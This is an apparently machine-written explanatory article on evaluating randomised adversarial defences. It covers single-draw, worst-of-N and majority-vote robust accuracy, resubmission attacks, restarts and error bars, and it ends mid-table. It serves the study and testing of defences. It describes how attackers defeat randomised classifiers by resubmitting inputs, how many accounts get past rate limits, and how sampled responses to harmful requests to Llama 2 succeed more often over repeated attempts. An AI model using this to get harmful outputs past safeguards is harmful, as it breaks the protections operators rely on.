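# How to evaluate randomised adversarial defences: single-draw tests, resubmission and robustness reporting

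## Randomised defences and how they are usually tested

A randomised adversarial defence protects a machine-learning model against deliberately altered inputs by making part of the model's computation random, so the same input may get different answers if submitted twice. Most of the early work concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers mostly test randomised classifiers as they test ordinary ones, by altering a set of pictures, submitting each one and counting how many the classifier still labels correctly. Unlike an ordinary classifier's count, which is fixed for a given set of altered pictures, a randomised classifier's count depends partly on chance.

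### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical one, in which a network called VGG correctly labels a photograph of a king penguin, but labels it a chihuahua after the attacker adds a pattern of pixel changes. The pattern is so faint that the authors magnify it tenfold for display.

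The exercise would be trivial if the attacker could change the picture freely, because he could paste in a chihuahua. Researchers therefore set a perturbation limit, written ε, on the distance between the original and the altered picture. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate or spread out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 limit of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by 255, the full range, or a thousand pixels by 8. The limit is only a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and robustness figures under different limits are not comparable.

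Attackers also differ in what they know. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the answers but has no access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the design of the defence. For a randomised defence, this includes how the system chooses its random numbers, but not necessarily which ones it will choose next.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights; the attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel. Starting from the original picture, usually with a small random offset, the attacker repeats the step

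x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

where y is the correct label, L the loss and α the step size, and Π moves the picture back inside the perturbation limit whenever a step has carried it outside. (This is the version for an L∞ limit.) An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one such step and stops.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper bound on the true one, because an image that is still classified correctly under PGD may be misclassified under a better attack. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that, for defences supported only by experiments, a tester can conclude at most that a specific attack found no error.

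### Where the randomness enters

A randomised classifier can be written as f(x; r), where x is the input and r is all the random numbers the defence uses between receiving the input and returning the label. One setting of r is called a draw, and the defence normally makes a new draw for each query. For a given input, the per-draw failure probability q is the chance that a new draw produces a wrong label. (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the complement, p = 1 − q.) For a deterministic classifier, q is always 0 or 1, but for a randomised one it can also be anything in between.

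The random draw differs between designs. Xie and colleagues put two random steps in front of an unchanged network. They resize a 299 × 299 pixel picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square, then pad it with zeros at random positions until it measures 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each picture, and the network labels one chosen at random. On 5,000 pictures that all four of their test networks had labelled correctly, accuracy with the random steps stayed between 97.3% and 99.3%, so the randomness reduces accuracy only slightly when nobody is attacking.

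Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, took the idea much further. Their system, BaRT, has a pool of 25 image transformations, including noise injection and reduced colour precision. It applies up to ten of them, chosen at random and in random order, to each picture before passing it to the network. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post from the same team, the researchers could defeat each transformation on its own. They hoped that no single perturbation would survive so many combinations. Accuracy on unattacked pictures drops more here, from 76% without BaRT to 65% with it.

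In randomised smoothing, one draw is a whole batch of noise. Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of strength σ is added to the picture. g itself is not random, but nobody can compute the label probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the working system runs n noisy copies through f and counts the labels. It returns the most common label if its lead passes a statistical test, and otherwise abstains. Chance enters only through this sampling, and matters less as n grows. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures with n = 100 and on 1% with n = 10,000. Smoothing also supports a mathematical guarantee about the ideal g.

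Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before it is classified. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise gradually. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) describe DiffPure, which adds noise to the incoming picture, runs the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The amount of noise needs tuning because, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too much destroys the picture's content and too little leaves the attacker's perturbation in place. *LightPure* (2024), which describes a faster purifier for phones, puts the necessary amount at 7.5% to 15% of the full diffusion process, depending on the dataset.

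Accounts of DiffPure differ on where its randomness lies. Nie and colleagues report that noise injection matters in both the forward and reverse stages, while Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as the only random component. The first account seems to fit the method better, because the reverse stage solves a stochastic differential equation, which has its own noise term. To hold the draw fixed, a tester would then have to fix the random numbers in both stages.

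Another family of defences randomises the classifier and leaves the input unchanged. The simplest version keeps several classifiers and picks one for each query; others sample the network's weights. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, build a pool of decision trees for tasks such as spam filtering and choose a random subset each time the filter runs. In their worked example, a spammer who faces one known tree needs to change one feature of the email, its share of dollar signs. He needs two changes against a majority vote of three trees, and three if the filter selects certain pairs of trees and passes the email only when both accept it. Some of that gain comes from the stricter voting rule, because a filter that always used one of those pairs, with no randomness, would force the same three changes.

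Language models raise the same measurement problem even when no one has installed a randomised defence. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers sample to get varied and natural text, and any effect on attackers is incidental, but a prompt that is refused once may get a full answer the next time it is submitted. Here a draw is the whole series of random choices behind one response, and q is the probability that the response counts as a successful attack. There is no correct label to compare the response with, so a person, a fixed rule or another model has to judge whether the attack succeeded, and that judge can make mistakes.

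### What early authors claimed for randomness

The first results looked very good. Xie and colleagues wrote that randomisation "makes the network much more robust to adversarial images", especially against iterative attacks, including white-box ones. They recognised that the strongest attacker would optimise against all 12,528 versions of a picture at once, but they dismissed this as "computationally impossible" and said the attack "may not even converge". Their entry came second among 107 teams in the defence track of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, a ranking that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) confirms.

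Raff and colleagues called BaRT "a resilient defense against even the most difficult attacks, such as PGD". Their main result was a 24-fold improvement in accuracy under attack, with BaRT labelling 36% of pictures correctly, compared with 1.5% for an earlier network trained on adversarial examples. Lucas and colleagues quote a more general claim from the same work, that randomness offers "a decision process that the adversary can not trivially circumvent". *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) added theoretical support by proving that some random mixture of classifiers outperforms any given deterministic classifier on worst-case adversarial risk. The proof concerns an idealised game between attacker and defender, so it does not show that any working system is robust.

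Later attacks overturned the experimental claims. Within months of the resizing-and-padding paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, bypassed that defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that optimises over the distribution of random transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports a similar result for a tuned BaRT-type defence, whose robust accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet was 70% under a baseline attack but 6% under a stronger one.

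Not all early work was optimistic. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) compared several randomised defences and found that careful use of randomness helped against attackers with limited knowledge, but could not deter one with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

### The usual test

The standard procedure is carried over from deterministic classifiers with little change. The tester collects images, often only those the classifier already labels correctly, and runs an attack such as PGD on each one. The tester then submits each final altered image to the defence once and reports the share labelled correctly. For a randomised defence, this share is a single-draw accuracy, because each image is tested on only one random draw.

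The 2017 competition worked in essentially this way. The organisers ran each defence on the altered pictures from every attack and gave it a point for each correct label. Entrants decided what one draw contained. In Xie and colleagues' submission, each scored answer came from averaging the network's output over 30 random resizings and paddings of the picture.

Some researchers score a defence more than once. In their own experiments, Xie and colleagues ran the defence three times and reported the average accuracy, because they found that it varied little between runs. Accuracy is measured over thousands of pictures, so it can stay stable even if individual pictures are classified correctly in one run and wrongly in another, as long as these changes roughly cancel out.

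### Where chance enters the result

The figure can change when someone repeats the whole test, because the attack may start from a different point, the attacker may see different draws while optimising, or the tester may score the final picture on a different draw.

An attack's starting point matters even when the defence is deterministic. Lucas and colleagues tested this on a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All. They used several methods to search small slices of the space around each test picture, identified the pictures with an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.5, and measured how many of these PGD found. It found 63% from one start, 86% from ten and 91% from twenty. On an undefended network, it found 92% from one start and all of them from ten. Because the defence made no random choices, the variation between runs came entirely from the attack's choice of start.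 A tester who ran PGD once would have counted the missed pictures as robust.

When the defence changes at every query, each gradient reflects only one draw, and a perturbation that works on the draws the attacker used may fail on others. Experiments by Xie and colleagues show how much less effective an attack can be on those other draws. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that also follows gradients, against one of their networks (Inception-v3) under three assumptions about what the attacker optimises against.

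| The attacker optimised against | Accuracy on that target | Accuracy on fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| The original network, without random steps | 0% | 96.9% |
| One fixed resizing-and-padding pattern | 1.1% | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns together (500 pictures) | 0.6% | 62.9% |

In every row the attack succeeded almost completely on the patterns it was optimised against, but much less often on fresh draws. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence for the defence. But optimising against 21 patterns instead of one had already lowered the defence's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, which suggests that the attacker had seen too few draws. Athalye and colleagues likewise concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

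The scoring draw is made after the altered picture is final. If the picture's q is 0.3, a single test has a 70% chance of recording it as correctly classified and a 30% chance of recording it as a success for the attacker, with the same picture, attack and defence. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* isolates this effect by crafting each picture once, then scoring the set ten times on different draws and giving a 95% confidence interval around the average. This interval covers only the variation between scoring draws. A new starting point, or other draws during optimisation, would have produced different pictures with different values of q.

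In practice, optimisation and scoring can overlap. Some attack software checks the label at every step and stops as soon as it sees a wrong one. If the tester counts that wrong label as a success, the attacker has had one draw for every step. If the tester instead saves the picture and submits it again, the result depends on one new draw, and the defence may well label the picture correctly.

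## What one random draw measures and what it misses

Each of the n attacked pictures in a test set has its own probability, q₁ to qₙ, that the defence fails on one random draw. The tester cannot see these probabilities directly. Even once the attacked pictures are fixed, there are several ways to combine the probabilities into one robust accuracy, and they can give very different numbers.

### Three accuracies from the same probabilities

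Average robust accuracy is the mean chance of a correct label on one draw:

average robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ (1 − qᵢ)

If the attacker submits each picture once, this is the share that the defence will label correctly on average.

Worst-of-N robust accuracy counts a picture only if the defence labels it correctly in all N draws. When the draws are independent, a picture passes with probability (1 − q)^N, as Lucas and colleagues point out, so the expected score is

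worst-of-N robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ (1 − qᵢ)^N

With N = 1, this equals the average. As N grows, every picture with q above zero eventually drops out, so the score falls towards the share of pictures whose q is exactly zero.

Majority-vote robust accuracy takes K draws of each picture and counts the picture if the correct label is the most common one. If K is odd and all the wrong answers for a picture are the same label, the correct label needs more than half the draws:

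majority-vote robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ P(Bᵢ > K/2), where Bᵢ ~ Binomial(K, 1 − qᵢ)

When the wrong answers are split between several labels, the correct one can win with fewer than half the draws, so the formula gives only a lower bound. A picture that gets the correct label on every draw also wins the vote, so majority-vote accuracy is an upper bound on worst-of-N accuracy for the same number of draws, as Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) note in *DiffBreak*, a study of diffusion purification. Majority-vote accuracy can be higher or lower than average single-draw accuracy. A picture with q = 0.2 is right on 80% of single draws and in 98% of nine-draw votes, but one with q = 0.6 is right on 40% of single draws and in only 27% of nine-draw votes.

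### What the usual test estimates

Let Xᵢ = 1 if the scoring draw gives picture i its correct label and Xᵢ = 0 otherwise. The expected value of Xᵢ is 1 − qᵢ. Single-draw accuracy is the mean of the Xᵢ, so its expected value is the mean of the 1 − qᵢ, which is the average robust accuracy. This makes it an unbiased estimate, so one run may come out high or low, but not systematically. This holds with only one draw per picture, however widely the qᵢ vary.

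This holds only if the tester scores the final picture on a new draw. Reusing the draws that selected the picture usually gives too low an estimate of robustness, because the search favours draws that were unlucky for the defence as well as damaging pictures. *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, reuses draws in this way when attacking diffusion purification. It scores several purifications at every step of the attack and reports the lowest robustness found at any step. That score is reasonable for an attacker who really gets all those attempts, but it does not estimate how the final picture would do on one new submission.

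When scoring uses a new random draw, single-draw accuracy does not overstate average robust accuracy. It becomes an overstatement when someone reads it as the chance of withstanding an attacker who keeps trying, or as the share of inputs that are safe. A picture with q = 0.2 passes a single test four times in five, but it survives ten submissions only about one time in nine.

Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions requires at least M draws per input. This is because the expected value of any score computed from N draws of an input is a polynomial in q of degree at most N, while the target, (1 − q)^M, has degree M. With fewer draws, the tester could still raise the observed share of correct labels to the power M, but the theorem also shows that this tends to overestimate robustness. With one draw, that share is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power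 changes nothing and the M-submission estimate equals the single-draw score. For DiffPure and ten submissions, Wang and colleagues report that this overstates robustness by 17.9 percentage points.

### Three defences that all score 80%

How large the gap is depends on how the failures are spread over the inputs. Consider three imaginary defences, each with an average robust accuracy of 80%:

| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
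|---|---|---|---|
| How inputs fail | 20% always fail, the rest never do | Every input fails with probability 0.2 | Half fail with probability 0.4, half never do |
| Expected single-draw accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-of-2 accuracy | 80% | 64% | 68% |
| Worst-of-10 accuracy | 80% | 10.7% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote over 9 draws | 80% | 98.0% | 86.7% |
| Inputs that never fail | 80% | 0% | 50% |

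Defence A behaves like a deterministic classifier. Resubmitting an input gains the attacker nothing, because each input either always fools the defence or never does. In B, every input has the same probability of surviving ten draws, 0.8^10 or 10.7%, so this is also the score for the whole set. In C, each input in the half that can fail survives ten draws with probability 0.6^10, about 0.6%, so nearly all the survivors are inputs that never fail.

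The ranking of the three also depends on the measure. B is by far the worst against an attacker with ten attempts, but it is the best if the system takes a vote, since for every input the correct label is the more likely one.

No analysis of single-draw results can distinguish the three defences, however large the test set. If the tester picks inputs at random and submits each one once, every submission has an 80% chance of a correct label under all three defences, so the number of correct labels follows the same binomial distribution. A second draw for each input can tell the defences apart, given enough inputs, because the two draws disagree for 32% of inputs in B and 24% in C, but never in A.

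B is in fact the lowest possible case for worst-of-N accuracy at a given average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions, the ones whose graphs curve upwards. For such a function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Writing p for 1 − q, the function p^N is convex between 0 and 1, so for any defence with average robust accuracy a,

a^N ≤ worst-of-N robust accuracy ≤ a

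For N of 2 or more, a defence reaches the lower limit only when every input has the same q, as in B. The upper limit holds because raising a probability to the power N never increases it, and a defence reaches that limit only when every q is 0 or 1, as in A. With an average of 80% and ten attempts, anything from 10.7% to 80% is possible. By the same reasoning, the share of inputs that never fail can be anything from zero to a.

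A persistent attacker does best when the failures are spread evenly across inputs. He needs only one success on each input, so if the failures are concentrated on a few inputs, some of them don't help him.

### Where real systems fall

Measured defences lie between A and B. Wang and colleagues tested three diffusion-based purifiers on 512 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten draws for each picture. Depending on the purifier, between 32.6% and 46.3% of the pictures under attack were labelled correctly on some draws and wrongly on others. Those shares probably understate how many pictures have a q strictly between 0 and 1, because ten draws can easily miss a small q. A picture with q = 0.05 has about a 60% chance of being labelled correctly on all ten.

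They also report average and worst-of-10 accuracy side by side. On pictures that no attacker had altered, DiffPure averaged 90.98% accuracy, but only 76.56% of the pictures got the correct label all ten times. The second figure would have been about 39% if every picture had the same q, and 91% if each picture either always or never failed. All the errors came from the 23% of pictures that failed at least once, so those pictures failed on almost four draws in ten on average. This is much closer to C than to B.

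Under their strongest attack at the larger L∞ limit, the two scores were 42.54% and 22.66%. If q were the same for every picture, worst-of-10 accuracy would have been only 0.02%, so here too q clearly differs a great deal between pictures. The attacked scores are less exactly comparable with each other, because the procedure keeps the lowest score found at any step.

A language-model experiment shows that the spread can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampler settings. They collected 49 responses for each request and setting, and computed two attack success rates: the chance that a single response succeeds, and the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeds.

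The single-response success rate stayed near 20% across most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, which makes the sampler choose unlikely tokens more often as it increases. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled in the average. But small chances add up over repeated attempts. A request with a 2% chance per response has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

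Chouldechova and colleagues treat the two rates as different estimands, meaning different quantities a study might try to estimate. On this view, comparing one system's single-response rate with another's best-of-49 rate is a mistake that more data would not fix. That seems right, and it applies equally to image classifiers. A single-draw accuracy of 80% and a worst-of-10 accuracy of 50% could describe the same defence, as they do in C.

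### How precise the average is

An unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the noise for language-model tests by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The same argument applies to attacked pictures. If a tester samples n pictures and makes N independent draws for each, the variance of the estimated average robust accuracy is

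[Var(q) + E(q(1 − q))/N] / n

Var(q) measures how much the failure probability q differs between pictures, and it enters because another sample of pictures would have been easier or harder. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome on one picture, and E averages it over pictures. Using more pictures shrinks the contribution of both terms, but more draws per picture shrink only the second.

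With one draw per picture, the two terms add up to a(1 − a), where a is again the average robust accuracy. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is then √(a(1 − a)/n). For 256 pictures and an accuracy of 50% it comes to 3.1 percentage points, which means a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. The spread of q has dropped out of the formula, so A, B and C have the same error bar as well as the same expected score. They separate only when the tester makes more draws. For 256 pictures, the standard errors in percentage points are:

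| Draws per picture | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 0 | 1.3 |

Extra draws are useless for A because they repeat the first result, but for B they are as good as extra pictures. Miller advises adding draws until E(q(1 − q))/N is small compared with Var(q), and gives an example in which q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Compared with one draw, two draws reduce the total variance in that example by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of draws can reduce it by more than two thirds.

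He also warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Ten draws on each of 256 pictures would then count as 2,560 observations, and the tester would report a standard error of 0.8 points for defence A when the true one is 2.5.

If a submission took the same compute whether the picture was new or already scored, the best way to estimate the average would be to score as many pictures as possible with one draw each. For a fixed total of n × N submissions, the second term of the variance is the same however the tester divides them, and the first is smallest when n is largest. In practice, crafting one attacked picture can take a hundred or more optimisation steps, each with several passes through the defence, so a few more scoring draws on a finished picture add little compute by comparison.

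Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which depends on which questions were sampled. Repeating the whole test on the same pictures shows only the prediction noise, which is small on a large set. With the 5,000 pictures that Xie and colleagues used, repeated runs of defence B would typically differ from their average by only about 0.6 points.

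The formula also requires each picture to get its own independent draws. If the tester uses one random seed for the whole set, so that every picture receives the same noise pattern, failures may cluster. The estimate is still unbiased over the choice of seed, but its error can be larger than the formula gives.

Small differences between attacks deserve the same caution. Kassis and colleagues tested on 256 pictures and rightly dismissed a gap of 1.17 points (three pictures) between two attacks as statistically insignificant. Even if both attacks ran on the same pictures and disagreed about only those three, all three would favour the same attack by chance a quarter of the time.

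### Is a single evaluation "statistically invalid"?

Kassis and colleagues call the usual test, which scores one purification, "statistically invalid" because one evaluation does not capture the probability of misclassification over all the purifications that might have occurred. They acknowledge that the test seems to match how designers intend the defence to work, which is to purify once and classify.

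This objection is correct for a single picture. One correct label rules out almost nothing, since a picture with q = 0.95 still passes one test in twenty. The objection is also correct if the tester wants to know about repeated attempts, where one draw per input can never be enough. But it fails for the average, because the errors on individual pictures largely cancel over the test set, leaving an unbiased estimate with a calculable standard error. Three points is a lot if two defences are close together, but it is ordinary sampling error. Single-draw scoring also does not inflate the average, although their phrase about inflated robustness estimates might suggest that it does. It gives a higher number than worst-of-10 scoring because it estimates a different quantity.

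They also object to average robust accuracy itself, even when the tester measures it with many draws. They argue that it conflates the failure of individual purified copies with the robustness of the input, and that a few fragile inputs can dominate it. They are right about the conflation, since A, B and C have the same average and nobody could tell from it whether a particular input is safe.

The claim that a few inputs dominate the average is much weaker. Each of n inputs has a weight of 1/n, so five pictures out of 256 that fail every time lower the average by only two points. A few inputs may well account for most of the failures, as they would in a small version of A, but they then count against the defence under worst-of-N and majority-vote scoring too. Worst-of-N penalises slightly fragile inputs more than the average does. A picture with q = 0.1 lowers the average by a tenth of its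 1/n weight, worst-of-10 accuracy by about two thirds of that weight, and nine-draw majority-vote accuracy by almost nothing.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the average is unreliable for deployment and prefer majority-vote accuracy. The right score depends on the deployment. For a system that classifies each input once, facing attackers who get one attempt per input, the average is the rate at which the defence holds. If attackers can resubmit, the relevant score is worst-of-N accuracy, with N set to the number of attempts they can make. Majority-vote accuracy applies only to a system that takes a vote before it answers, not to one that purifies each input once and then classifies it.

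## The attacker who submits the same input again

Lucas and colleagues built a threat model (a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do) in which the attacker keeps submitting the same input and wins as soon as the classifier makes one mistake. They call the effect the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who ask for the same thing until their parents give in. They conclude that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to this attacker than a deterministic one.

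### What the argument assumes

Resubmission attacks assume that one success is enough. That is true for someone who wants to log in to an account or get one banned picture past an upload filter, but less true for a bulk spammer. If he sends 10,000 copies of a message and the filter draws fresh randomness for each, giving each a 1% chance of passing, about 100 arrive. A fixed-draw version of the filter, which keeps one random seed for every query, lets through either all the copies or none, but the average over seeds is still 100. The spammer gains from fresh randomness only if the first delivered copy is worth much more to him than the others.

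Each attempt must also take little money or effort. Lucas and colleagues consider a setting where this holds, querying carries no risk, and fooling the model brings a large reward.

The attacker submits the same input each time, so he has nothing to optimise. He needs no gradients or knowledge of the model, only the returned label so that he knows when to stop. Several people can share the work because it doesn't matter who submits the input.

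Finally, each attempt has to get a new, independent draw, and the defender controls whether it does. A system that stores its answer to each input, or resets its random number generator to the same seed before each query, will repeat its first answer however often the attacker resubmits the input.

If all this holds, each attempt multiplies the defence's chance of survival by 1 − q, so it survives N attempts with probability (1 − q)^N, as in worst-of-N accuracy. The attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For an input with q = 1%, this probability exceeds 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. The attacker needs 1/q attempts on average, which is 100 here.

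### Is the fixed-draw version always safer?

Lucas and colleagues compare the randomised classifier with its fixed-draw version. They say the randomised classifier's chance of labelling an input correctly N times in a row is guaranteed not to exceed the fixed-draw version's accuracy.

For a particular input and seed, a classifier with its random draw fixed can be less robust to resubmission than the randomised classifier. The fixed-draw version labels the input correctly every time or never. If the randomised classifier mislabels the input with probability q = 0.2 on each independent draw, one seed in five produces a fixed-draw version that always fails on that input, while the randomised classifier still has a 64% chance of labelling it correctly on both of two attempts.

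The claim does hold on average over the seed. A version with a randomly chosen fixed seed labels the input correctly with probability 1 − q, however often the attacker submits it. For two or more attempts, (1 − q)^N is smaller than this unless q is 0 or 1. The published argument starts from the same average, since someone had to choose the fixed seed at random once, but its last step applies the result to each input separately.

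The argument also works without averages. If the randomised classifier's first draw is the one the fixed-draw version uses, it must survive that draw to survive all N attempts, so it never does better than the fixed-draw version on that sequence of draws.

Using a whole test set makes an unlucky seed less likely to matter, but does not rule it out. If one seed in five makes a defence fail on every picture, the fixed-draw version scores 0% on those seeds and 100% on the others. The randomised version, with separate draws for each picture, has an expected worst-of-2 accuracy of 64%, so a bad fixed seed scores below it. This exception disappears with more attempts, because the randomised score falls towards the share of pictures that never fail, and every seed gets those right.

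All these comparisons assume the attacker already has an input. An attacker who knows the fixed seed can also craft an input against it. Lucas and colleagues test this in separate experiments. An input that beats the fixed-draw version works every time, so an attacker who needs to succeed often may prefer that version to the randomised one.

### The smoothing experiment

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they ran 100,000 noisy copies through the base classifier, shuffled the resulting labels and divided them into groups of n. The most common label in each group represents one answer from a smoothing system that uses n copies. This gave them 100,000 answers per picture for n = 1 and 1,000 for n = 100, the value they take from the original smoothing work.

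They used the share of wrong answers to estimate q for that picture, then calculated the picture's chance of surviving N attempts from that estimate. The fixed-draw version uses the same noise for every query, so they needed only one answer from it for each picture and each n.

Fixed-draw accuracy stays constant as the number of attempts, n, increases, because repeating a query changes nothing. Randomised accuracy falls as n increases, and it was below fixed-draw accuracy at every n tested, including the published value of 100.

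A vote of 100 noisy copies removes most of the randomness but leaves some for pictures near a decision boundary. Suppose there are two possible labels and the base classifier gets 60% of a picture's noisy copies right. A prediction from one copy is wrong 40% of the time, and a vote of 100 is wrong about 2% of the time (if a coin flip settles ties). If an attacker submits the picture 100 times, the chance that every vote is right is only about 11%. For a picture with 90% of its copies classified correctly, a wrong vote is so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would produce one.

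The formula guarantees some decline if any picture has a q strictly between 0 and 1. The experiment shows that votes of 100 leave enough such pictures for the decline to be visible. The measured curve may be slightly too high for large N, because a picture with no wrong answers among 1,000 counts as never failing. Its real q could still be 0.3%, which would give it a 26% chance of failing within 100 attempts.

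The experiment is limited evidence about attacks on the published defence for two reasons. First, the pictures came from the test set, and the description includes only the defence's own noise, with no adversarial perturbation. The falling curve therefore shows how unreliable the defence is on ordinary pictures. Second, the regrouped votes always return a label, whereas the procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter abstains when the leading label's margin is too small. On the 60% picture, that procedure would usually abstain or answer correctly. An abstention may still be a nuisance, but it does not give the attacker the wrong label he wants.

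### Restarts and checks during the attack

Resubmission is easy to confuse with an attack restart, in which the attacker runs the optimisation again from a new starting point. A restart normally ends in a different altered picture with its own q, so it can help even against a deterministic classifier, where resubmission is useless.

Against a randomised defence, testers often combine the two without meaning to. Suppose a tester runs R restarts, scores each final picture on a new draw, and counts the original as broken if any of them fools the defence. The chance of no failure is

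(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_R)

where each q belongs to a different final picture. Even if every restart returned exactly the same picture, this would fall as (1 − q)^R. The tester could then credit the search with an improvement that came entirely from the extra draws.

Checking for success at every optimisation step adds many more draws. Kassis and colleagues ran attacks of up to 100 steps on CIFAR-10, with ten purifications at each step, and stopped at the first success. For their worst-of-10 score, one wrong label at any step counted as success, so an attack could use up to 1,000 draws per picture. If each draw had a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong label, a 100-step attack would have a 99% chance of success under this test. Submitting the final version of the picture ten times would have only a 5% chance of producing at least one wrong label.

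The larger figure is realistic if the attacker queries the deployed system at every step, because each check is then a real attempt and a wrong label is a real success. A white-box attacker will more likely optimise on his own copy, and the resulting input still has to fool the deployed system on a new random draw.

To test resubmission alone, the tester finishes the attack and then submits the final picture repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues describe such a protocol by Liu and colleagues, in which the tester purifies the final picture 20 times and counts the attack as successful if the defence fails on any of them. Kassis and colleagues consider this weaker than checking at every step. It is a weaker attack, but it matches the Nag Factor's assumptions much more closely.

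### Can the defender block the attacker?

Many systems limit the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory whose face-recognition system allows each user five attempts. They advise defenders to work out how many resubmissions an attacker could make and to test with at least that many draws. Their main experiments use ten draws.

Kassis and colleagues interpret the figure of ten as the point at which the system would block the attacker, and reply that attackers often face no such limit. Their examples of stateless settings are spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material. A stateless filter keeps no record linking one submission to the next, so the sender can retry indefinitely.

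This is a good objection to treating ten as a standard number, but it applies much less to the advice from Wang and colleagues, who let the defender choose the number. For a stateless filter, the number is very large, and only inputs with an extremely small q are safe.

Kassis and colleagues add that even a system that keeps records cannot control which random path a submission takes. That is true, and the first attempt may succeed, but limiting the number of attempts still helps a great deal. If each attempt has a q = 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to five attempts succeeds 4.9% of the time, whereas one with no limit would almost certainly succeed eventually.

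The limit must apply to the attacker, but a system may only be able to apply it to an account. An attacker with 100 accounts and five attempts on each has 500 attempts, which raises the chance of success from 4.9% to 99.3%. Refusing exact repeats does not help much either, because the attacker can change one pixel very slightly. This creates a new file but hardly alters q under Gaussian smoothing.

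### Clean pictures fail too

Unaltered pictures can also fail under repeated submission. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) encountered this when testing their defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*. The defence adds noise to the network's internal features 100 times per picture and returns the most frequent label. On CIFAR-10, it rejects the picture if that label appears fewer than 33 times.

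They warn that repeated attacks on one picture could lower the measured accuracy by chance, because the classifier will probably reject even a clean picture at least once in enough attempts. They therefore used the same noise vectors throughout each series of attacks. With the noise fixed, increasing the number of starts of a 100-step PGD attack from one to ten lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 54.61% to 54.57%.

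This was a sensible way for them to check whether the search had missed damaging pictures. But the test removes the fresh draws that a resubmitting attacker relies on, so the result applies to the deployed system only if that system also reuses its noise. Addepalli and colleagues mention reusing the noise as an option. For the version with fresh noise, they put the chance that a picture counted as correct gets a wrong class at 0.0045 per evaluation. If we take this figure at face value as q, the chance of at least one wrong class in 100 submissions is 36%.

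Testers can answer the objection without turning off the randomness by also submitting the unaltered pictures N times and reporting their worst-of-N accuracy beside the attacked one. Wang and colleagues give these figures for DiffPure and two other purifiers: GDMP, which uses the incoming picture to guide the purification, and LM, which adjusts the picture to make it more probable under the diffusion model.

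| Dataset (no attack) | Purifier | Average accuracy | Correct in all ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% |
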